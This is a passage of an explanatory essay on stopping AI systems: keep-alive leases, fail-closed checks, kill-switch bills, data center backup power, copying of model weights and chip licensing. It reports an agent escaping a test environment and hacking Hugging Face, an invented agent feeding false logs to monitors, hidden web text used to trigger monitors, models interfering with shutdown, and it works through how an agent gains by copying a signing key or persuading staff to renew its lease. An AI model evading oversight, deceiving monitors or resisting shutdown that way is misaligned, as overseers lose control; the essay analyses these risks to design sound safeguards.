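Stopping after two misses instead of three would raise the total to 315,000 stops a year, and waiting for a fourth would lower it to about one every three years. Each extra miss adds only ten seconds to the time a server runs after a real loss of contact. On these figures, needless stops are easy to tolerate.

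But network faults tend to last. Suppose that the average loss stays at one signal in 1,000, but each lost signal has an even chance of being followed by another. Misses then come in bursts, which begin about once in every 2,000 signals, and a quarter of the bursts reach the three misses that stop a server. Each server would stop about 390 times a year, more than once a day. An engineer choosing how many misses should trigger a stop therefore needs to know how long real gaps last, because the average loss rate can be badly misleading.

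### One fault that stops everything

When one server stops, others can take over its work, but if the permission service fails, all 100,000 stop at about the same time. A three-hour outage loses 300,000 server-hours, more than 5,000 times the yearly loss from random faults. If a person must spend one minute releasing each server, the restart takes nearly 1,700 hours of work. Staff under pressure would probably release them all with a script, skipping the inspection that a person was meant to do.

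A stop that costs one turbine's owner a few hundred dollars can black out a state if enough turbines stop at once. On September 28, 2016, a storm in South Australia damaged transmission lines and caused a series of voltage dips. Protective settings in many turbines allowed only a few dips before the machines reduced power. Nine wind farms cut their output by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds, the main link to the neighboring state overloaded and tripped, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

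Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, had a comparable failure on June 12, 2025. Its Service Control system checks incoming requests against rules such as usage quotas. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Google's incident report on the cause. On May 29, engineers had added a new quota check without proper error handling. They released the code region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. That change came two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and spread to every region. Service Control then began crashing worldwide.

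An outage at GitLab, which hosts software projects, began about five minutes after the policy change and ended nearly three hours later, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Spotify and Fitbit also had trouble, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025). Cyber Security News counts more than 60 affected Google products, including Vertex AI, Google's platform for running AI models. The outage also took down Google's system for announcing outages, so its first public report came about an hour late. Some customers lost their monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud, according to Google's incident report, which the ticketing company Ventrata reproduced for its own customers.

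BTW Media's *One policy every region* points out that existing streaming and infrastructure resources were mostly unaffected. The failed checks applied to new requests, and machines that were already running needed no further check. If leases had required every machine to get a renewal from Service Control each minute, the ones that kept working on June 12 would have stopped too. A default stop therefore makes an outage of the checking service more damaging than it was for Google.

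Operators can limit the damage by dividing a fleet among, say, ten separate permission services, so that one crash stops only a tenth of the servers. Google's case shows how this can go wrong, because Google released the code region by region but sent the data that triggered the fault everywhere. Operators should release new rules for granting permission as slowly as new code. But an order to cancel an agent's permission has to spread quickly, so it needs a separate route and a format simple enough for engineers to test every possible version of the order.

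### Whether a broken check should refuse or allow

Google promised to rebuild Service Control so that it fails open. If one check breaks, the service will skip it and keep serving requests. This is reasonable for quotas, because the worst likely result is that some customers exceed their allowance for a few hours.

The classic argument for failing closed appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless it has explicit permission to grant it. When a faulty mechanism refuses legitimate requests, users complain and somebody repairs it, but nobody may notice one that allows forbidden requests, because ordinary users rarely make them. The Google outage fits this argument, since customers noticed within minutes that the check was refusing everything. A check that had silently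 stopped working might have stayed broken for months.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise keeping protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible. Service Control failed because of an added feature. A permission service for AI agents would be safer if it only granted, renewed and canceled permission, even if combining it with billing or quotas would save money.

The choice between failing open and failing closed can be put as a comparison of costs. Let S be the harm from stopping everything during an outage of the permission service, H the harm that a working stop would prevent in a real emergency, and d the probability that such an emergency coincides with the outage. Failing closed is better when

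d · H > S

Suppose emergencies happen at random, once in ten years on average, and an outage lasts three hours. Then d is about one in 29,000, and failing closed makes sense only if the emergency would do about 29,000 times as much harm as the outage. Failing closed would therefore be hard to justify for most business software.

But outages and emergencies may share a cause. An attacker who takes over an agent might disable the permission service first, or a network fault might cut off the operators and the service together. If one outage in 100 comes with a real loss of control, the emergency needs to be only 100 times as harmful as the outage. This condition is much easier to meet in research on the most capable models, where a pause causes some delay and an escape could do great harm. That may help explain why OpenAI chose to have Control Room fail closed. A hospital that uses AI for triage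 has a much larger S and might reasonably choose differently for the same model.

The choice can differ for each type of action an agent takes. During an outage, the agent's gateway could still let it read files but refuse payments and deletions. This lowers S because part of the work continues, and it still blocks many of the actions that can't be undone.

### Causing an outage through the stop

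Saltzer and Schroeder count "unauthorized denial of use" as a security violation, alongside stealing information and altering it. A default stop makes this kind of attack easier, because an attacker only has to block the system's keep-alive signal, for example by cutting a cable or flooding the network. Good cryptography can prevent an attacker from forging the signal to keep the system running without permission, but it can't ensure that the real signal arrives.

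The attack can also be short. With a 60-second lease, flooding the permission service with traffic for two minutes would stop every agent that depends on it. If staff then needed three hours to inspect and release the agents, the outage would last 90 times as long as the attack. An attacker could use this for extortion, or to disable an AI system that defends a network just before breaking into that network.

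Digital signatures help indirectly. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. If the permission service signs each lease along with its expiry time, operators can send copies over several routes, including ones they do not trust, because nobody en route can alter a lease or use it after it expires. An attacker then has to block all the routes at once. The signing service is still a single target. A second one elsewhere would help only if operators could reliably switch off both when they wanted the agents to stop.

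An attacker might also trigger the monitor by hiding text in a web page that makes an agent's reasoning look alarming when the agent reads it, and the monitor would then pause a healthy job. Suppose every alert shortens a job's lease to 30 minutes, and ten reviewers each need ten minutes to clear an alert. They can clear 30 alerts before the leases run out, so if the attacker sets off 100 at once, 70 healthy jobs stop. Extending all the leases whenever the queue gets long would prevent this, but an attacker could then flood the queue to keep a misbehaving agent running.

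### Why operators bypass a stop

If a fleet has 315 needless stops a year and one real loss of control every ten years, only about one stop in 3,150 is genuine. An engineer who has restarted hundreds of servers without finding anything wrong will expect the next server to be fine, and will nearly always be right. Disabling the stop then seems like ordinary maintenance. At Havøygavlen, the engineer who overrode the battery lockout got the turbine running, and nothing went wrong until the grid failed.

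The pressure to grant exemptions is greatest where a stop costs the most money. A large customer whose payments halt twice in a month will demand an exemption and has the influence to get one. The agents with the widest access to money and infrastructure often belong to such customers, so after a few years of exemptions the default stop may cover only the least important systems.

A bypass can still be necessary. Google's engineers ended the June 2025 outage with a "red button" that turned off the faulty part of Service Control. They had deployed it everywhere about 40 minutes after the trouble began, but the largest region took over two hours longer to recover because its restarting servers overloaded a database they all needed. An AI company whose permission service crashed would want a similar button, but an intruder or a misbehaving agent would also have reason to use it.

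The bypass could be a lease too. Two people would have to approve it, it would cover named systems, and it would expire after a few hours unless they renewed it. A forgotten bypass would then end on its own, unlike the jumper wires at Altona. The company would also have to treat needless stops as faults and repair their causes, because otherwise staff would keep renewing the bypass every few hours.

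### Commanded stops in law

Lawmakers have concentrated on the commanded stop. The most detailed federal text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a system's output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. The bill does not address lost connections, so a company could comply with a stop button that works only while the network does.

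The bill would not require companies to test the button either. Officials would audit compliance only after ordering a shutdown, so a dormant failure might go unnoticed until then. The bill also sets no limit on how long a stop may take. Companies would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that they had carried out an order, and could pay up to $20 million a day for violating it.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules and could fill some of these gaps. It would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Within 180 days, it would also publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could include a default stop.

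In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch. An executive order of September 18, 2026 revived the idea, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order assigned work to state agencies but did not itself require any company to build a stop. Five days later, an emergency shutoff was still only one of the proposals under consideration, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

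The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes independently verified plans for shutting models down and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. This improves on the federal bill, because a demonstration can expose a stop that does not work. The requirement would be more useful if developers had to repeat the demonstration after major changes to their systems, and if one demonstration involved disconnecting the operators and waiting to see whether the system stops on its own.

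Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and some medical devices, and it concerns the people who oversee a system rather than government orders. They must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Of the three texts, only this one names a safe state as the goal, so a button that left a database half migrated would arguably fall short. Somebody still has to press the button, so it is a commanded stop. Article 15 comes closer to a default stop when it mentions "fail-safe plans", but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

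These texts are at very different stages. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Two weeks later, Lieu argued that Congress needed to pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill switch requirements as proposals, including a Senate bill and one from Representative Kean. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

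California legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit supporter that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The European Act has been law since 2024 and originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk obligations, including Article 14. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to 16 months.

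### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The House bill does say who would decide: the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The decision would not require prior agreement from a court or an independent technical body.

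The evidence required is less clear. The secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Some of the qualifying events are measurable, such as unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, but a stop ordered after such harm comes late. Others require no damage and could justify acting sooner. A system qualifies if it sabotages a shutdown instruction or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that last category could include a coding agent that misunderstood its task and rewrote the wrong program. The requirement that an order be proportionate would help in such a case, but the bill sets no standard of proof.

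It also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, this happened during an internal evaluation. The bill leaves open whether the exclusion would end when the agent got out or cover the whole episode, which is odd given how recent the incident was.

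A mistaken order could last for some time. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the secretary would have five more days to answer, while the order stayed in force. If the secretary did not answer, the bill would count that as a refusal, so the order would stand by default. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. No clause makes the order expire. If orders lapsed after a few days unless officials renewed them with fresh evidence, a mistake would be less harmful, and the power would be less useful for pressuring a company for unrelated reasons.

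Supporters reply that the present situation is worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that slips out of human control. The government can also already stop models without a dedicated power to do so. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department placed export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The stop was needless for users the controls were never meant to cover, and it happened because the available way to stop the models affected far more people than the order required.

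Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to work out where an incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to verify that it worked. Blocking one account may be enough to stop a criminal who is using a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its owner's knowledge may require several broader interventions at different companies, and nobody may know at first where it is running. Officials may act too late if they wait for good answers, but they may shut down far more than they need to if they don't.

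A law could require AI systems to stop by default when nobody can send them an order, but it would have to specify how long a system may run after its operators lose contact and which services may switch to a backup instead of stopping. It should also let each operator control its own keep-alive signal, because if every company's models needed a renewal from the same government server, one crash like Google's would stop them all.

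## Backup power, copies and permission built into chips

When the grid fails, stored energy stops a wind turbine but keeps a data center's computers running. Many people would first suggest cutting the electricity if an AI system got out of control, but power loss is the emergency data centers are best prepared for.

### How data centers outlast the grid

NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the backup power equipment. An uninterruptible power supply sits between the grid and the computers and switches them to batteries at once when the voltage sags. The batteries hold enough energy to cover a brief disturbance or, in a full outage, to run the computers until a generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel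 engine starts. The flywheel's large spinning mass helps protect the computers, whereas a turbine's makes it dangerous when the grid fails.

On July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's controls tried repeatedly to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data center load left the grid. According to NERC, the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. Many sites had a control that counted voltage dips. It typically switched the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody reconnected the site by hand. About 1,260 megawatts left at the third dip and did not return for hours.

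A larger transfer followed on July 22, 2026, when part of a line in northern Virginia pulled loose from its fitting. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of data center load moved to backup power, the largest such transfer it has ever experienced. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that the load moved in two waves. About three-quarters switched first, which raised the voltage on the lines, and the high voltage caused the rest to switch 67 seconds later. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

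Backup power can also last much longer. *Data Centers and Outages*, a newsletter article by Gottlieb that cites Virginia's environmental regulator, describes a substation fire in summer 2025 that left data centers in Loudoun County on backup power for several days.

Backup power starts when a data center loses grid power, whether a storm or a government order caused the loss. In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection, and call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. If a site stores enough diesel for 48 hours, its computers can run for two days after the utility cuts the power, or longer if fuel deliveries continue.

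An emergency shutdown has to cut the backup power supply as well as the main one, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) specifies. The paper also recommends keeping AI chips in separate buildings, because unplugging a whole data center harms anyone who relies on the other computing there. If AI chips do share a building with other computing, staff can unplug particular chips or servers, and cameras or inspectors can confirm that they did.

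Engineers could place an electrical default stop downstream of the backup power. A switch between the uninterruptible supply and the AI servers would stay closed only while it received a keep-alive signal, like the 24-volt circuit on the Sandia turbines. If the signal disappeared, the AI servers would lose power, while the batteries and generators kept running the cooling system and other customers' machines. The servers would stop too abruptly to finish a batch of database changes, so the switch would work better as a last resort than as an everyday safeguard.

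Grid regulators are working on a different problem, which is that data centers disconnect from the grid too readily. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the July 2026 event that the sites "should not disconnect from the grid" over a fault that the protection system had cleared normally. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals on such loads to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in November. Rules that keep data centers connected through a voltage dip would steady the grid, but they would not make data centers easier to turn off.

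### Six steps and the people who control them

Colgan and colleagues put the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in order, with cutting the power last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
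| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
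| 5. Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data center operator | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

The white paper illustrates the ladder with an invented case. A medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a data center that rents space to many companies. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It gives the firm false logs, so monitoring finds nothing, and it creates so many new credentials that no complete list exists. The model's developer cannot shut the agent down because the license gave the developer no control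 over the agent or its servers.

If each of the first five steps failed one time in four, independently of the others, all five would fail in about one incident in 1,000. The invented case shows why that figure would be much too low. False logs defeat the first step and delay the other four, because nobody revokes a credential or applies to a court before noticing a problem. Colgan and colleagues similarly warn that a capable system might deceive or pressure the people involved.

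The guide by Feldgoise and colleagues describes levels of intervention, which helps show who could act in such a case. At the software level, a model provider can restrict an account's access or block a particular harness. This takes moments but works only on models the provider is running. At the network level, a carrier can block addresses without access to the model. At the physical level, the data center's operator can disconnect a chip or a whole building, even if the tenant's administrators are locked out, but may not know what the tenant's servers are doing. The company that first notices the trouble may not control any of these levels.

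Two stops are more likely to be independent if different organizations control them. A firm could revoke its agent's credentials and also arrange for the data center's staff to unplug a named group of servers when the firm telephones. The call would have to work even if the firm's network and login system were down, and the staff would need a way to check who was calling. If the rental contract gave the staff permission in advance, they wouldn't have to work out during an emergency whether they were allowed to unplug the servers.

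Without such an agreement, legal action would be slow. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because its computers are harming people elsewhere. Authorities could eventually get a court order, but an agent might have copied itself to another site by then. Colgan and colleagues base their case on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that somebody can identify, rather than on a threat to civilization, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

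Identifying the hardware is hard. NERC's draft rules, as Wharton summarizes them, would require data centers to register if they draw at least 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines. But running a model takes much less computing than training it. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so even a model that needed ten such servers would use only about 0.2% of the threshold.

### A blade has one location, but a model can have many

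A turbine blade can't leave its hub, but a model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. AI companies copy them routinely, because they serve one model from many data centers and keep backups. Shutting down one site leaves the others running, and shutting down all of the company's sites doesn't remove copies that somebody has stolen or that an AI agent has sent elsewhere.

The time needed to copy the weights over a network is

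t = 8S / B

where S is the size of the file in bytes, B the speed of the connection in bits per second, and 8 the number of bits in a byte. A file of one terabyte, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each, takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A stop that has to prevent a second copy from running must satisfy

t_detect + t_order + t_cut < t_copy + t_start

where the left side is the time to detect the problem, order the stop and carry it out, and the right side is the time to copy the model and start it on another machine. If starting it takes an hour, the people in charge have about 73 minutes for everything. OpenAI's staff took twice that long in September 2026 to stop a run by hand on the company's own systems.

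Running the file also requires suitable hardware. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least six chips with 192 gigabytes each, so an ordinary laptop could store a copy but not run it. Smaller models can run on much less. An agent might not have to move any weights if it can send its instructions and notes to another machine and buy access to a similar model there. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can relocate faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

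Operators can increase the time it takes to copy a model out of a data center by limiting outgoing traffic from its servers. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to leave. The limit works even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it is closer to a turbine's default stop than an alarm is. It is more practical for services that send text than for those that send video, which needs much more bandwidth. It also doesn't prevent someone from carrying a copy out on a disk.

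If the weights on a stolen disk are encrypted, and a separate service releases the decryption key only to approved machines, the stolen file is useless by itself. The weights have to be decrypted inside a chip before the model can run, so this protection is only as strong as the chip and the service that approves machines.

Researchers have begun to treat a model's ability to copy itself as a warning sign. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues list autonomous replication, deception and self-preservation among the abilities that could let a model escape human oversight. They warn that containment may not work if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

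Copies also complicate the restart. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines containment as halting an incident by denying the system the computers, networks and power it needs. Removing the threat is a separate task that has to come before the restrictions end, because dormant copies on other devices could start up again. Sandia's technicians inspect one turbine after an emergency stop, but after an AI incident somebody would have to inspect every machine the system might have reached, probably without a complete list.

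Leases don't solve the problem either, because nothing in a file of weights makes a different owner's server check for one.

### One program on every server

The spring in a turbine's emergency valve pushes with a force that depends on its stiffness and compression. It can corrode or crack, but editing a file can't reverse its direction. A software check is easier to reverse, because one wrong setting can make it approve every request it should refuse, and an automatic update can spread that setting to an entire fleet in minutes. Software safeguards in turbines have the same weakness, which is how the engineer at Havøygavlen was able to disable the battery lockout.

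Engineers can make accidental changes harder by having each server verify a digital signature on the checking program before starting it. Altering the check would then require the signing key as well as access to the server. But a signature only shows who approved the program, and people often approve faulty programs. Google's engineers, for example, had followed their normal process when they released the quota check that crashed Service Control.

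A turbine's three blade drives can differ from one another, but data centers usually run the same version of a program on thousands of servers because a single version is easier to maintain. A bug that prevents stopping is then on every one of those servers.

The power failures in Virginia show how uniform design can affect a whole region. According to an analysis in POWER Magazine, no individual setting was wrong, since switching to batteries does a data center almost no harm and losing a rack of servers is expensive. But companies copied the same designs from one campus to the next, so many sites disconnected together. NERC did find differences in how sites reconnect. Battery systems typically return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, whereas flywheel systems usually have to be reconnected by hand.

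Requiring two separately written checks to approve each action would reduce the risk that one bug lets everything through. It would also cause more needless stops, because an error in either check could block a legitimate request. Programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the risk falls by less than multiplying the two checks' failure rates would suggest. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written to the same specification, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

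Uniformity does have one advantage. If every server runs the same check in the same configuration, engineers can learn a lot about the rest by testing a few, and they can repair them all with one correction, whereas turbine technicians have to climb each tower.

### Chips that need permission to run

One reply to these problems is to build the default stop into the chip instead of the software. In Mark Nitzberg's version, which Hall quotes, each data center chip stops working unless it receives a message from "the authorities" every minute. Such a chip would need permission wherever it was and whatever program it was running, including a stolen copy of a model.

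Most of the detailed proposals come from work on export controls and treaties. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* that governments could use security features inside AI chips to enforce rules about the chips. A few months later, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) described a specific design called offline licensing, which works much like a prepaid meter.

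A counter in the chip holds the number of clock cycles the chip may still run, and every cycle reduces it by one. Before the counter reaches zero, the owner asks a licensing authority for more cycles. The authority writes a license that names the chip and a number of cycles, and signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid and the license names the right chip, the counter goes up.

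Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. The time that a license lasts is

t = N / f

where N is the number of cycles and f the chip's clock speed. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, the example lasts almost seven days. A license equivalent to Nitzberg's one-minute message would allow about 10¹¹ cycles.

The signature prevents an owner from forging a license but not from reusing a real one. To prevent this, the chip can generate a new random number for each request and accept only a license that contains that number. The counter also has to be inside the chip, where outside software can't write to it. If its value were stored in ordinary memory, the owner could save a copy on Monday, run the chip until Friday and then restore Monday's value. One simple design erases the remaining allowance whenever the power goes off, so that the chip needs a new license at every start.

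A determined owner would attack the check itself. Petrie's first design puts the check in firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. An attacker might look for a bug in it, or reinstall an older version with a known bug, so the chip also has to refuse unsigned and outdated firmware. Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), replaces the single check with thousands of separate security blocks spread across the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares such mechanisms, describes each block as a dead man's switch controlling a piece of logic the chip can't do without. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks one at a time, on a chip whose smallest parts are too small to see.

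The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion. Reliability is more of a concern, because the chip works only if every block does. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips would lose at least one block annually. And since the blocks would share one design and accept the same authority's signature, a logical error in the design or a stolen key would defeat them all.

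A chip with a counter can stop without a network connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that licensing can work on computers with no internet connection, since someone can deliver a license on a disk or memory stick. When new licenses stop arriving, the allowance runs out and the chip stops. No current proposal comes closer to the energy stored in a turbine's hub, because the trigger is already inside the machine.

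Most of the proposals aim to catch smuggled chips or limit large training runs, so they are less suited to emergencies. A week-long license is reasonable for those purposes but far too long when an agent is breaking into hospitals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that cover a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip stops or runs at reduced capacity. A work limit ends a big training run quickly, but an agent that uses its chip lightly could make the same allowance last for months. Reduced capacity would slow an agent down but might not prevent its next action.

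Shorter licenses stop a chip sooner but create more work for the authority. With ten million chips, weekly licenses require about 17 signatures a second, and one-minute licenses require about 167,000. The authority could instead broadcast one signed message a minute for all the chips, but then it could not stop one chip without stopping the rest. A workable compromise would be to broadcast a separate message for each data center.

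### How far off the chips are

Petrie's 2024 paper estimated that, in the best case, a firmware version could within 12 months reach both new chips and those already sold, and sturdier hardware could follow in new chips within two to four years, between 2026 and 2028. Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said the main barrier to using such mechanisms was the engineering work of building and integrating them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that operating licenses would require manufacturers to harden the chips in production, and noted that mechanisms able to resist an adversary may be difficult to design.

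In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treated development time as a central unsolved problem. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace what people already own. Chipmakers also may not want to build it. In August 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly rejected kill switches in its products, saying they would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

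Suppose that every new AI chip had the feature from 2029 and that the world's total AI computing power doubled each year. After three years, chips without the feature would provide only an eighth of the total, but that would still be as much computing power as the entire world had in 2029. A frontier developer might find these older chips too slow for its next training run, but there would be plenty of them for someone who only wanted to run a copied model.

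Even on a licensed chip, somebody has to decide to withhold the license. In the invented case from Brown University, the firm has a verified account and pays its bills, and its logs look normal. An authority that renewed licenses for every customer in good standing would keep renewing this firm's. The chip protects against tampering with the software and the loss of the operators' network, but it doesn't help if the authority doesn't know what the chip is being used for.

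### Who holds the key

Whoever signs the licenses can switch off every chip that requires one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the main objection to remote disabling is political, since many states would not accept a single authority with that much leverage over them. A government could use this power in a trade dispute or against a domestic critic, and even if it never did, other countries would have to plan for the possibility. They might buy chips without the feature, and the system would then cover only the most cooperative owners.

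The key can also be lost. If a fire destroyed the only copy, no one could sign another license, and every chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Keeping duplicates reduces this risk but gives thieves more places to steal the key from. Short licenses would not protect against theft, because a thief with the key could keep signing new ones. If the authority abandoned the stolen key, chips with no network connection would not receive the update and would still accept the thief's licenses.

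Cryptographers can divide the signing power so that, for example, a valid license requires any three of five offices. No single office could then stop the chips or keep them running on its own. If each office were out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others, licenses would be unavailable for about five minutes a year, compared with more than three and a half days if a single office issued them. The choice of three is as much political as technical. If each office were in a different country, requiring all five would give each country a veto over everyone's computing, and requiring only one would let any country keep a dangerous system running against the wishes of the other four.

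A lost key would affect the power grid too. A stopped chip draws much less electricity than a busy one, so if all the licenses in a region expired together, the load would fall abruptly, as it did in Virginia in July 2026. If chips drawing 3,800 megawatts held hour-long licenses with scattered starting times, their load would fall by about 63 megawatts a minute, which grid operators could handle far more easily than the sudden loss of almost 3,000. One-minute licenses would expire too quickly for such a gradual decline, so chips that used them would need to reduce their power in stages after the last license expired. A dangerous system would keep some of its computing power during those extra minutes.

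## When the system being stopped has a stake in the outcome

Wind can break a turbine blade, but it can't plan a way around the spring that feathers the blade. An AI agent that pursues a goal does plan, and for many goals a good plan includes staying in operation, even if the agent has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so once somebody has switched it off.

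Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent and that a stop before the end is worth 0. ("Worth" describes only what the agent would choose.) The agent runs on a lease, and there is a 30% chance that the keep-alive signal will lapse before the task is finished. If the agent leaves the signal alone, it can expect

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

For a cost of 1, it can secure the signal, perhaps by copying the key that signs the renewals. It then finishes for certain and ends up with 9. Securing the signal gains 3 for a cost of 1, so an agent that only maximizes this value will do it. The general condition is

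p · (V − S) > c

where p is the chance of a lapse, V the value of finishing, S the value of a stop and c the cost of securing the signal.

### From blocking an order to keeping a signal

The arithmetic is the same for a commanded stop that operators have a 30% chance of using, but the agent then gains from a cut cable or a disabled alarm, because either could keep the stop order from arriving. Under a default stop, a cut cable would end the agent's run, so it gains instead from forging the signal, finding a second route for it, or persuading staff to keep renewing the lease. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes the same problem with a cruder stop, in which a person sits ready to blow up a misbehaving AI. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

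A default stop helps operators detect resistance. An agent that controls its own loop can defeat a stop order by ignoring it, but it has to act to defeat a default stop, and actions leave records. Security staff can also focus on the likely targets, which are the signing key, the permission service and the people who approve renewals.

A more reliable signal weakens the agent's motive to secure it. If engineers repaired enough loose connectors to reduce the chance of a lapse from 30% to 5%, securing the signal would gain the agent only 0.5, less than the 1 it would give up to do so. But most of the remaining lapses might be stops that the operators intended. And if the task were worth 100, securing the signal would gain the agent 5, again more than it would give up.

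The example assumes that the agent values nothing except its task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that people who argue for catastrophic risk need such assumptions but rarely defend them. An agent might also value what people want. If acting against its operators counted as a loss of 5, securing the signal would leave it with 4 instead of 9, so it would do better to leave the signal alone. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers this evidence too narrow to show that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

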